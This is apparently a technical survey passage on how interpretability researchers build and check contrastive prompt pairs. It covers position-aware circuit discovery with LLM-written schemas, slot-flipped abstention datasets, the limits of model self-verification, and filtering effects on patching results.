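CircuitKIT drops or pads pairs whose two prompts differ in length. Differences in length between pairs also cause problems. Suppose one clean prompt begins "The war lasted from" and another begins "The Black Plague lasted from". Each can match its own corrupted prompt in length, but "lasted" is the third word in one example and the fourth in the other. A circuit search combines scores from hundreds of examples, and it can't combine them position by position when the same position holds different parts of the sentence.

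Circuit searches usually handle prompts of unequal length by adding up each edge's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the positional information and uses a language model to label the parts of each prompt, so that the search can treat "war" and "Black Plague" as the same part. The prompts come from existing datasets, and the language model only divides them into labelled stretches of text. It doesn't write contrastive pairs.

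### Two errors from adding over positions

EAP gives each edge a single score summed over positions, so the edge ends up in the circuit at every position or at none. Haklay and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong, which they illustrate with small made-up scores:

| Error | Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
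| | C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Overestimation | A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| | C | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the upper half, edge A has by far the largest effect at both positions, but the effects push the answer in opposite directions, so the sum ranks it last. In the lower half, edge A has the largest effect at any single position, but the sum again ranks it last because the other two edges have moderate effects at both positions. The resulting circuit omits important edges because of cancellation and includes less important ones because of overestimation.

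To see how much cancellation and overestimation matter in practice, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in several ways. For cancellation, they compared summing the signed scores over positions with summing the absolute scores. For overestimation, they compared summing the absolute scores with keeping only the largest. The table gives the share of top-ranked edges that differed between the two rankings in each comparison. The control columns show how much a ranking changed when they applied the same method to different subsets of the data.

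| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The order of the edges changed too. In the top 1%, the rank correlation was 0.76 for cancellation and 0.77 for overestimation, compared with 0.98 in both controls. Roughly 55 of the about 325 edges in the top 1% would change with the method.

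The cancellation figures are more convincing than the overestimation figures. An edge with large scores of opposite sign does affect the answer, so it is a mistake to rank edges by a sum in which those scores cancel. The overestimation figures show that two reasonable rankings disagree, but not that the one based on the largest score is right. Whether a strong effect at one position should count for more than weak effects at ten depends on what the circuit is for.

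Many studies still ignore token positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, defines its circuits by edges between components, so it makes no claim about whether the model works differently at different positions.

### Scoring edges between positions

Haklay and colleagues call their method position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP). It makes a copy of every component at each position and scores each copy's edges separately. It also scores edges between positions, which ordinary EAP leaves out even though attention heads move information between positions.

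At each position, an attention head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, which gives a set of attention weights, and its output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$z_t = W_O \, \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K_t^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_t$$

Here $K_t$ and $V_t$ hold the keys and values up to position $t$, $d$ is the length of a key, and $W_O$ converts the result into something the head can add to the residual stream. To score an edge from an earlier position, PEAP replaces one of these vectors with its value from the corrupted run and recalculates the head's output, $z'_t$. The score then has the same form as in EAP:

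$$(z_t - z'_t)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_t}$$

Replacing a value changes what the head copies from the earlier position. Replacing a key changes how strongly the head attends to that position, and replacing the query changes how the head distributes its attention across positions. For a head at the end of the sentence about Mary and John, the value, key and query are three separate edges.

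When each position counts separately, GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on average on indirect-object prompts, and Llama-3-8B has nearly 26 million. PEAP builds a circuit from these edges, starting at the model's output at the last position. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest unsigned score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. Once the circuit reaches the chosen size, PEAP removes any component that has no path back to the input.

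Haklay and colleagues first tried PEAP on Greater-Than, the year-range task that Bian and colleagues also used, in which the second year must be later than the first. The corrupted prompt again changes a starting year such as 1741 to 1701. All the prompts follow one template and have the same number of tokens, so this test needed no labels. PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as the position-agnostic ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from the definition, because a position-agnostic circuit that includes an edge at one position must include it at every position.

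### What a schema does

Most datasets aren't this regular. Wang and colleagues handled several templates for the indirect-object task by hand-picking five tokens that every template shared, such as the two names and the last word. A schema generalises this to an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. Each span is a run of consecutive tokens with one role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could be labelled "Subject", as could the longer span "Black Plague" in another prompt.

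The search then works on a simplified graph in which each span counts as one position. Suppose $e$ is an edge in this graph, from a component in one span to a component in the same span or a later one. For an example $x$, let $f_x(e)$ be the set of token-level edges that connect the same two components and start and end in those spans. If $s_x(e')$ is the PEAP score of a token-level edge $e'$, the score of $e$ over a dataset $D$ is

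$$s(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} s_x(e')$$

The inner sum adds the scores within the spans, and the outer sum averages over examples. For example, if an edge scores 0.6 at "war" in one prompt, and 0.1 at "Black" and 0.5 at "Plague" in another, its score for the Subject span is 0.6 in both prompts, so the average is 0.6. To test the finished circuit on a particular prompt, the procedure replaces each edge in the simplified graph with all the token-level edges it stands for.

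The formula adds signed scores, so positive and negative scores within a span can still cancel. If the edge scored 0.4 at "Black" and −0.4 at "Plague", it would get zero for that example. Longer spans create more opportunities for cancellation, and a schema with one span for the whole prompt would bring back the original problem. Very short spans would avoid it, but they are hard to match across prompts with different wording. The method's usefulness therefore depends on where the span boundaries are placed.

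### Writing and applying the schema

People can write schemas, but they need to know both the task and something about how the target model handles it, and then they have to label every prompt. Haklay and colleagues gave both jobs to a language model, in the following steps:

1. Draw three groups of five prompts from the dataset and ask the labelling model for a separate schema for each group. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt and leave no token out.
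2. Show it all 15 prompts and the three drafts, and ask for one merged schema.
3. Have it apply the merged schema to each of the 15 prompts. If a result breaks a rule, explain the error and let it try again, up to three times.
4. Accept the schema if it works on at least 80% of these prompts. Otherwise, describe the problems to the labelling model and start again.
5. Apply the accepted schema to every prompt in the dataset, one at a time.

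A program checks that each labelled prompt contains all the spans in the right order, with no extra ones, and that each token belongs to exactly one span. The program treats an empty span as an error at first, but accepts it after several failed attempts to fill it. Haklay and colleagues gave the labelling model no worked examples because they didn't want to influence where it put the boundaries.

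One of their published cases uses the prompt "While Jason and Crystal were commuting to the hospital, Jason gave a kiss to". The labelling model put "Jason and Crystal" in one span and gave the second "Jason" its own span. Six more spans covered the opening word, the commute, the comma, the verb "gave", the kiss and the final "to".

This is a sensible description of the sentence, and it passes every check. But it has an obvious weakness for circuit analysis, because it puts the two names the model has to distinguish in the same span.

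A full run counted as successful if at least 90% of the dataset's prompts had valid labels. The researchers dropped prompts with invalid labels, so each circuit came from a slightly different set of examples, but they compared all circuits on the same test prompts. They ran each setting three times and kept the run with the most valid labels. Three runs were usually enough to get one success, and the repeats were necessary because only 28 of the 42 reported runs reached 90%. On one version of the indirect-object task, three runs with the same instructions produced valid labels for 48%, 92% and 89% of the prompts.

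All these runs used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the labelling model. Haklay and colleagues also tried Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, but neither met the thresholds for valid labels. All three models date from 2024, so these failures are weak evidence about whether newer models could produce valid labels.

### Marking the tokens that matter to the target model

A labelling model that sees only the text will divide it by grammar and meaning, and the target model may not divide it that way. To give the labelling model some information about the target, Haklay and colleagues attached a mask to each example, which marks every token as important or not. They calculated it from a saliency score, which measures how strongly the target model's output responds to a token:

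$$a(t) = \left\lVert e_t \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$, and $M$ is the task metric, such as the logit difference. A softmax turns the scores for a prompt into shares that add up to 1. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the mask marks a token as important if its share is greater than $1/n$, the share each token would get if all of them mattered equally.

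For the prompt "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", the mask marked both mentions of Michael, along with "Matthew" and "afterwards". Masks for similar prompts differed, and some also marked a comma or the "and" between the names. The labelling model was therefore instructed to give a token its own span only if the masks marked that kind of token in many examples. The resulting schema had separate spans for the first person, the second person and the person who acts later, which avoids the weakness in the example about Jason and Crystal.

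They also considered measuring importance by patching each token's embedding or by adding up the estimated effects of all the components at a position. Both methods led to similar schemas. They chose the saliency score because it needs only the prompt, while the other methods needed a separate dataset to supply replacement values.

### Generated and human schemas compared

Haklay and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B with three tasks, using 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They ran the indirect-object task on both models, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. They ran Greater-Than only on GPT-2 small, because Llama's tokeniser splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and Llama got none of the answers right. They ran the third task, Winobias, only on Llama. It tests whether gender stereotypes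 affect how a model interprets a pronoun.

Their main measure was hard faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token. They also reported soft faithfulness, the circuit's score on the task metric divided by the full model's. They preferred hard faithfulness because it is closer to what the model actually does.

On all three tasks, circuits that used a schema reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than position-agnostic circuits. Schemas written from the text alone worked well, and adding the mask generally improved them. Haklay and colleagues conclude that schemas generated with the mask gave circuits as faithful as those from human schemas, and sometimes more faithful.

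The mask helped most clearly with the starting year in Greater-Than. GPT-2 small's tokenizer splits 1741 into two tokens, "17" and "41". Without the mask, the labelling model put the whole year in one span, as most people would read it. With the mask, it gave each token its own span, matching the human schema. The circuit found using the undivided year was less faithful at small sizes but became more faithful as it grew.

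A likely reason is that the clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to and including "17". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "17" are also identical and contribute nothing to the score. But if "17" and "41" are in one span, every edge the search selects for "41" is also included at "17", which adds edges to the circuit that don't affect the score. Where the span boundary should go here depends as much on the task and the corrupted prompt as on the sentence.

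The results on the other tasks are less uniform than the overall conclusion suggests. On the indirect-object task with Llama, the generated schemas did slightly better in the main comparison, but over all three runs human schemas, generated schemas with the mask and generated schemas without it did not differ significantly. On Winobias, the human schema generally matched the model's top answer best and tended to reach a given level of faithfulness with fewer edges. Haklay and colleagues suggest that it picked up important components earlier.

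The human schemas drew on earlier work. The one for the indirect-object task extends the five roles that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The researchers also used it for Llama, though they acknowledge that it may not suit the larger model. The Greater-Than schema came from the original study of that task, and the Winobias schema came from the dataset's creators. The generated schemas matched good existing ones, which is useful, but we don't know how they would compare with schemas that an expert had fitted to Llama.

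All three tasks are built from templates. Greater-Than has one template, the indirect-object task has 15, and Winobias has 33 pairs. Haklay and colleagues call Greater-Than a trivial case because each word could have its own span. The experiments show that labels can align prompts built from a few dozen sentence patterns, but they don't test prompts that people wrote freely.

### Why Winobias had no obvious corrupted prompt

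In a typical Winobias prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them". The model must then complete a second sentence by naming the person "she" refers to. The sensible answer is "doctor", since someone with too many apples would give them away. On prompts like this, where the sensible answer goes against the stereotype, Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped answer 65% of the time and the sensible one 35%. Haklay and colleagues kept only the prompts where it chose the stereotyped answer, because they wanted to find the components behind the bias.

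The hard part of editing this prompt is deciding which edit to use. The table shows three possibilities. The last column gives the model's more frequent answer. The percentages are for all prompts of that type, including prompts about many other professions.

| Change to the prompt | Sensible answer | Llama's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doctor | Nurse (65%) |
| "She" becomes "he" | Doctor | Doctor (79%) |
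| The doctor and the nurse change places | Nurse | Nurse (82%) |
| "Had too many of them" becomes "might like them" | Nurse | Nurse (76%) |

Changing the pronoun usually changes the model's answer, so it would make a workable pair. But the reason for giving the apples is the same in both prompts, so patching would reveal little about how the model uses that reason. The other two edits change the sensible answer, but the model already output "nurse" before the edits and usually still does, so there is usually no change in output to trace. The last edit also shortens the prompt.

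Haklay and colleagues say that each choice would isolate only part of the circuit for coreference, the task of working out what a pronoun refers to. They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of examples. They averaged over 16 prompts, covering both pronouns and both the stereotyped and the unstereotyped answer, and expected this to recover more of the coreference circuit. They used the same averages to find and test the circuits.

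Averaging avoids choosing one edit, but the contrast still depends on the 16 prompts, so the search will tend to miss components that respond only to what those prompts share, such as the closing question about a pronoun. The averaged activations may also be unlike any the model produces on real text. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a set of edges shared by many circuits for a copying task retained some accuracy when the remaining activations came from corrupted prompts, but its accuracy collapsed under mean ablation in the three largest models tested.

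Small Winobias circuits tended to favour the sensible answer, even though the full model gave the stereotyped one on every prompt in the set. The bias returned as the circuits grew. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers, but they didn't examine individual components to check.

### Equal length inside a pair

Schemas align different examples, but PEAP still requires the two prompts in each pair to align token by token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) sets the same condition for EAP.

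In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied how models grade text, for example by rating a review from 1 to 5. They used PEAP without schemas and had to handle length differences both within and between pairs. For each pair, they took two existing texts with opposite labels, such as a five-star and a one-star review, and required both prompts to have exactly the same number of tokens. To combine pairs of different lengths, they counted positions from the end, so that the final "Rating:" always lined up.

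This is much simpler than writing a schema, and it works for the instructions at the end of the prompt, which are the same every time. But it doesn't match words in the reviews by role. The twentieth token from the end might be an adjective in one review and part of a restaurant's name in another. This mismatch can also occur within a pair, because its two reviews can differ in topic and style as well as sentiment. The pairs are therefore far from minimal, although Feldhus and colleagues call them minimal pairs.

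They also had to keep scores from cancelling across examples. The clean prompt deserved the higher rating in half of their pairs and the corrupted prompt in the other half, so adding the scores could have hidden a real effect. They multiplied each pair's scores by +1 or −1, depending on which prompt the model rated higher. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

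### Decisions left to people

The labelling pipeline starts after someone has chosen a task, a metric and a way to corrupt the prompts. In this study, all three tasks came from earlier research, as did the corrupted prompts for two of them. The researchers chose how to corrupt the prompts for Winobias, the task where this choice was hardest.

Haklay and colleagues also had to sort the prompts before giving them to the labelling model, because a schema requires its spans to come in the same order in every prompt. Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. If the indirect object comes before the subject in one prompt and after it in another, an edge between the two spans would have to point in both directions. They therefore split the indirect-object prompts into two datasets by the order of the names, and divided the Winobias prompts into eight. A single schema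 could cover both orders by putting both names in one span, but that would mix their signals.

Labels don't always need a fixed order. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses simple rules to label each token in a model's written reasoning by type, such as quantity, operator or entity, and then groups patching results by label. This is enough to compare the effects of different kinds of token. Order matters for a circuit, though, because a circuit also has to show what passes from one part of the prompt to another.

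Labels can also pass the program's checks and still be wrong. In the prompt about Michael and Matthew, the labelling model could put "and afterwards" in the span for the argument instead of the one for the change of time. The program would accept this because every token would have one label and the spans would be in order. To find out how often labels were wrong, a person applied the generated schemas to each template by hand. The labelling model's output matched the person's labels on 82% to 100% of spans, depending on the task and the target model, and on more than 88% in most settings.

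Haklay and colleagues removed the invalid labels but kept the wrong ones, because they saw no feasible general way to filter them automatically. They expected wrong labels to affect the circuit's faithfulness. But a low faithfulness score could also come from a poor schema, an unsuitable corrupted prompt or a mechanism that needs more edges, so someone would still have to read the labelled prompts to find the cause.

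## Question pairs written and checked by a language model

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used a language model to write new prompts, whereas Haklay and colleagues used one only to label existing prompts. They studied abstention, or declining to answer, and compared three reasons for it: the question is ambiguous, the target model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. For each reason, they needed pairs in which the target model should decline one prompt and answer the other.

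Earlier studies of refusal took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another. Two datasets usually also differ in topic, style and length, so comparing them mixes these differences with the one under study. Itai and colleagues instead changed one part of an existing question and kept the rest, a method they call slot-flipping. One of their published pairs is "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" and the same question without "2006". The target model should answer the first question but ask for clarification on the second, because more than one film has that title.

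### Three phases

The generator was Kimi-K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It worked with ordinary programs in three phases:

1. **Building candidates.** Kimi-K3 read existing datasets and extracted phrases to insert later. It took names with several possible meanings from a set of ambiguous questions, invented names from a dataset about fictional things, and harmless tasks from a set of everyday instructions. It labelled each phrase with a type, such as person or place. The researchers then filtered out duplicates, phrases that were too long and phrases outside a fixed list of types.
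2. **Flipping the slot.** Kimi-K3 took a question from another dataset, replaced the key phrase with an empty slot, chose a suitable candidate and filled the slot with it. To make a question ambiguous, it could also just delete the detail that identified a single answer, as in the question about *Casino Royale*.
3. **Post-processing.** A program rejected pairs with leftover placeholders, unsuitable lengths, too much change from the original question, or traces of the phrase that should have gone. Kimi-K3 then answered several yes-or-no questions about each remaining pair, which had to pass all of them.

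Kimi-K3 wrote the flipped questions at a temperature of 0.7 and verified them at 0.0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always chooses the most likely one. Kimi-K3 wrote only one prompt in each pair, because the other came from an existing dataset.

| Reason to decline | Existing prompt | What Kimi-K3 changed | Pairs built | Pairs kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
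| Ambiguity | Clear question | Identifying detail or topic | 1,200 | 1,199 | 1 |
| Missing knowledge | Question about something real | Name | 1,000 | 767 | 233 |
| Harm | Harmful request | Action and object | 500 | 377 | 123 |

A pair could fail either the program's rules or Kimi-K3's check, and Itai and colleagues don't report how many failed each one, so we can't tell how much Kimi-K3's check contributed. For ambiguity, the two checks together rejected one pair in 1,200. Most of these pairs may well be good, since deleting a year is an easy edit, but a lenient check would also reject few pairs.

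The size of the edit also varies with the reason for declining. In the published example for missing knowledge, a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* becomes one about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. In the example for harm, a tutorial on picking a front-door lock becomes one on drafting a weekly meal plan. The second edit removes the harm but also changes the topic from burglary to cooking, so the pair is confounded.

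### How the pairs were used

Itai and colleagues didn't use these pairs for activation patching or to find a circuit. They used them to calculate a direction in the target model's residual stream that separates prompts it should decline from prompts it should answer. For each reason, they took 64 pairs and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} x(q_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} x(q_i^{-})$$

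Here $q_i^{+}$ is the prompt to decline, $q_i^{-}$ is the prompt to answer, and $x(q)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $q$ in a given layer. The researchers scaled $r$ to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model was responding, a technique called activation steering. The model should decline more often when the multiple is positive and less often when it is negative.

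They tested this on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 128 more pairs for each reason. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, subtracting the directions reduced abstention for all three reasons. Adding them increased abstention for ambiguous questions and missing knowledge. Abstention could not increase for harmful requests because Qwen3-4B already declined all of them.

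Directions from slot-flipped pairs had a stronger effect than directions from separate datasets. This supports the idea that closer pairs give a cleaner signal, but the test questions were also slot-flipped, which favours directions found the same way. Itai and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test whether the directions work on other kinds of question.

This use of the pairs also has looser requirements than activation patching. The formula depends only on two averages, so pairing the prompts differently would give exactly the same direction, and mistakes in a few pairs would have little effect. It also uses only the last token, so the prompts don't need equal lengths. Itai and colleagues don't report matching token lengths. Their filter counted characters, and deleting "2006" makes the prompt at least one token shorter, so EAP could not use that pair unchanged.

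The paper doesn't report that people checked a sample of the pairs, and the pipeline didn't check whether the target model behaved as intended. For example, when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, Qwen3-4B answered 1940 instead of asking which bill. The model should have abstained, so a search for an abstention circuit would have to leave this prompt out.

### What a self-check can miss

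Itai and colleagues acknowledge that Kimi-K3's biases could enter the dataset both when it writes a pair and when it verifies one. For ambiguity, Kimi-K3 checked whether the clear question had exactly one right answer, whether the other had several, whether both were about the same topic, and whether they differed only in the intended part. Narrow checks like these can still catch writing mistakes, such as an edit that leaves the question as clear as before.

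The checks are less likely to catch Kimi-K3's own factual errors. If the model wrongly treats a film title as unique, it may write an ambiguous question and then approve it for the same reason. Verifying at temperature zero makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't correct the error.

The check can also miss flaws that none of its questions cover. The clear question about when *Casino Royale* came out contains its own answer in the phrase "the 2006 film". It meets all four conditions, since it has one right answer and differs from the ambiguous question only in the intended detail. But the target model can answer it by copying the year from the prompt instead of recalling it, so a component that copies dates could appear to help decide whether to abstain. Because Kimi-K3 judged each pair separately, the check also couldn't detect patterns across the dataset, such as ambiguous questions tending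 to be shorter than clear ones.

Some evidence suggests that models are especially likely to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, six models judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how often it accepted wrong answers in general.

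Using a different model as the verifier should help, but models make many of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested how well language models check pairs they didn't write. They used 348 pairs of English sentences from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark in which only one sentence in each pair is supposed to be acceptable. About 20 people had judged each pair, and for 19 pairs, at most half of them chose the sentence that was supposed to be acceptable.

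Three language models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Agreement was high mainly because most of the labels were right. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people didn't support, while a single person caught 47%. Tang and Qu also showed the models the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it, which is closer to Kimi-K3's task. The models then caught 28% to 40% of the bad labels but wrongly flagged more good ones. These percentages are rough because there were only 19 bad labels, but they show why a high pass rate is weak evidence that a dataset is sound.

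Minimality may be the hardest condition to meet. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), three researchers checked edits that a language model had made to introduce faults into papers. They judged that 90% of the edits had the intended effect and 91% were plausible, but only 79% were minimal.

A small human check would help a lot. If 5% of the pairs in a large dataset were faulty, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none of them. Someone who found no faults in such a sample could therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate was below 5%, provided they could recognise the faults.

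### A more supervised version

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a similar dataset with more supervision in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to help design 20 topic categories, which people then checked. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote pairs of requests from shared templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" In one request, the target was fictional or otherwise unsupported, so the model being studied should refuse for lack of knowledge. In the other, the target was real but sensitive, so the model should refuse for safety reasons.

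Automated checks left 384 pairs. Son and colleagues then added an answerable version of each request to make sets of four. Of these sets, 269 passed further checks, and they kept the 213 on which all six target models refused and answered as intended. People also checked a random sample to confirm that the distinction was clear and the wording natural.

Their results suggest that conclusions about a model could depend on how researchers build the pairs. They compared the directions for the two kinds of refusal using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where the directions were most alike, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Itai and colleagues got only 0.19 between their directions for missing knowledge and harm, using the layers where steering had the most effect.

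The pairs probably contributed to the gap, but we can't attribute it to them alone because the two studies also used different models and chose layers differently. Son and colleagues' four prompts share a topic and a template, so the change from a refused request to an answerable one can be similar for both kinds of refusal. Itai and colleagues instead took their factual questions and harmful requests from unrelated datasets.

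### Pairs built by a program

The program in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* builds both prompts without a language model. It generates facts and rules made of letters, such as "L is true" and "If L then N", and uses a search algorithm to find the correct chain of reasoning. It then corrupts the problem in one of five ways, each designed to change a particular decision.

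In one example, rule 3 of the clean prompt is "If L then N", and the target model has to name the rule that leads from L to N. The corrupted prompt puts "If L then N" in rule 2 and gives rule 3 a condition that isn't met. The correct token changes from 3 to 2, while the prompt keeps the same length and format. The edit also overwrites the old rule 2, so it isn't perfectly minimal, but the researchers know exactly what changed and where.

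They used this information to patch attention heads at the edited text, to look for heads that read the rules, and at the token just before the decision, to look for heads that choose one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching about 3% of the heads just before the decision closed nearly all of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs when the model was choosing a rule or a fact.

The slot-flipped pairs couldn't easily support this experiment. Their prompts aren't aligned, and a model can decline in many different words, so no single token stands for abstention. But they cover a much wider range of subjects, in wording closer to what people actually use:

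| | Written by Kimi-K3 | Built by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Films, novels, everyday tasks and harmful requests | Letters and numbered rules |
| Correct behaviour | Judged by a language model | Calculated |
| Length | Limited by character count | Equal in tokens |
| What the experiment measures | Whether the whole response declines | The score of one token against another |

The researchers also tested their findings beyond the generated problems, on two existing logic benchmarks. Switching off the heads they had found reduced accuracy much more than switching off random heads did. These benchmarks use sentences instead of letters but still state every rule explicitly, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to free-form reasoning.

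### Keeping only the pairs that work

Even a well-written pair is useless for patching if the target model responds to both prompts the same way, so researchers often filter pairs by its responses. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of why models miscount the letters in words. One of their clean prompts is "The number of a's in apple is", and the corrupted prompt replaces "apple" with "ada", which changes the correct answer from 1 to 2.

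They defined $\Delta$ as the logit of the clean prompt's right answer minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers, and kept a pair only if

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}} > 0.5$$

The first condition ensures that the model favours the right answer on the clean prompt. The second removes pairs whose gap is too small to give a reliable patching score, such as a prompt and its paraphrase. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* uses almost the same cut-off, keeping pairs with a difference of at least 0.5.

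The filter could have a large effect on the letter-counting data. The dataset had equal numbers of prompts with the answers 1, 2 and 3, but the models' accuracy was close to chance, and Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" most of the time. Suppose its logits for 1, 2 and 3 are usually about 5, 3 and 2, whatever the word. If the right answer is 1, $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If it is 2 or 3, $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is −0.5 or −2, and the filter removes the pair.

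In most of the remaining pairs, the right answer would then be 1 and the corruption would happen to make the model less likely to output "1". Patching them could reveal what makes the model output "1", which isn't necessarily how it counts. Datta and colleagues don't report how many pairs the filter removed or which answers remained, so we don't know how strong this effect was.

Their averaging method also favours large effects because it weights each score by its own size. For scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.37, but the weighted average is 0.75.

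A made-up example shows how filtering can change which component seems most important. Suppose we have ten pairs of questions about real and invented novels. Four of the invented titles look obviously fake, and the logit difference between declining and answering changes by 4 between the two prompts. The other six titles sound plausible, and the difference changes by only 0.4. Head A responds to strange-looking names, while head B responds to whether the model remembers anything about the book. Their patching scores might be:

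| Pairs | Number | Change in logit difference | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously fake titles | 4 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Plausible titles | 6 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average over all pairs | 10 | | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Average after filtering at 0.5 | 4 | | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Before filtering, head B has the higher average. Filtering removes every plausible title, so head A then has a much higher average and head B looks unimportant. Testing the circuit on new pairs wouldn't reveal the problem if those pairs went through the same filter.

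Keeping all ten pairs also makes the results noisier, because a measurement error of 0.1 logits changes the score by 0.25 for a plausible title, compared with only 0.025 for an obviously fake one. Another option is to divide the total restored logit difference by the total gap across all pairs. This prevents extreme scores without removing any pairs, but it gives head A 0.71 and head B 0.18, because the easy pairs still dominate the totals. Reporting the easy and hard pairs separately would be more informative, with more hard pairs added to reduce the noise.

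Some filtering is necessary, but the result then applies only to the kinds of prompt that remain. Son and colleagues required all six models to behave correctly, which removed 56 of their 269 sets. They acknowledge that their dataset may underrepresent ambiguous and borderline requests.

A language-model check can have a similar effect even without running the target model. Tang and Qu asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate sentences from BLiMP and a similar benchmark in Quebec French. Among pairs whose labels most people supported, ten smaller language models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those that Gemini's ratings flagged as doubtful than on those that passed. Pairs that a single person flagged were also harder, but by only 13.7 points in a comparable test.

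In one French pair, 92% of native speakers chose the intended sentence, but most of the automatic checks flagged the pair and only two of the ten smaller models got it right. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. It would be good to try this with the 357 pairs that Itai and colleagues discarded.

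## Asking a model for the smallest edit that changes an answer

The filters in the previous section remove pairs whose edit had too little effect. It would be better to get an edit of the right size from the start, but the target model may not be able to write one, even though the answer that has to change is its own. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to revise an input so that their own answer would change. Most of the edits were either much larger than necessary or too small to work.

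### Finding the true minimum in a table

Ordinary text has too many possible edits to list, so nobody can tell whether a given edit is the smallest one that changes the answer. Mayne and colleagues used small tables instead. One table contains 1,600 houses, covering every combination of 20 areas, five bedroom counts, four bathroom counts and four floor counts. A template turned each row into a prompt asking whether the house cost more than $1.5 million, and each model answered for all 1,600. The researchers could then find the smallest edit for any house by looking up the nearest row with the other answer.

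The other two tables work the same way. In one, the question is whether a person earns over $50,000, given age and education. In the other, it is whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The answers don't have to be true of real people or houses, since the task is to change the model's answer.

"Nearest" needs a measure of distance. The researchers used Gower's distance, which for these tables is the average change per feature, as a fraction of that feature's range:

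$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are two rows and $p$ is the number of features. Areas run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so adding 500 square feet to a house moves it by (500/9,500)/4 = 0.013. Adding a bedroom moves it by (1/4)/4 = 0.063.

An edit is valid if the model gives the other answer when it sees the revised input in a new conversation. Validity is the share of edits that pass this test. For valid edits, the excess distance measures how much further the edit went than it had to:

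$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

where $z^*$ is the nearest row with the other answer. Take a house of 6,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and suppose that adding 1,000 square feet would be enough to change the answer. That edit has a distance of 0.026. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the table, the distance is 0.564, so the excess is about 0.54.

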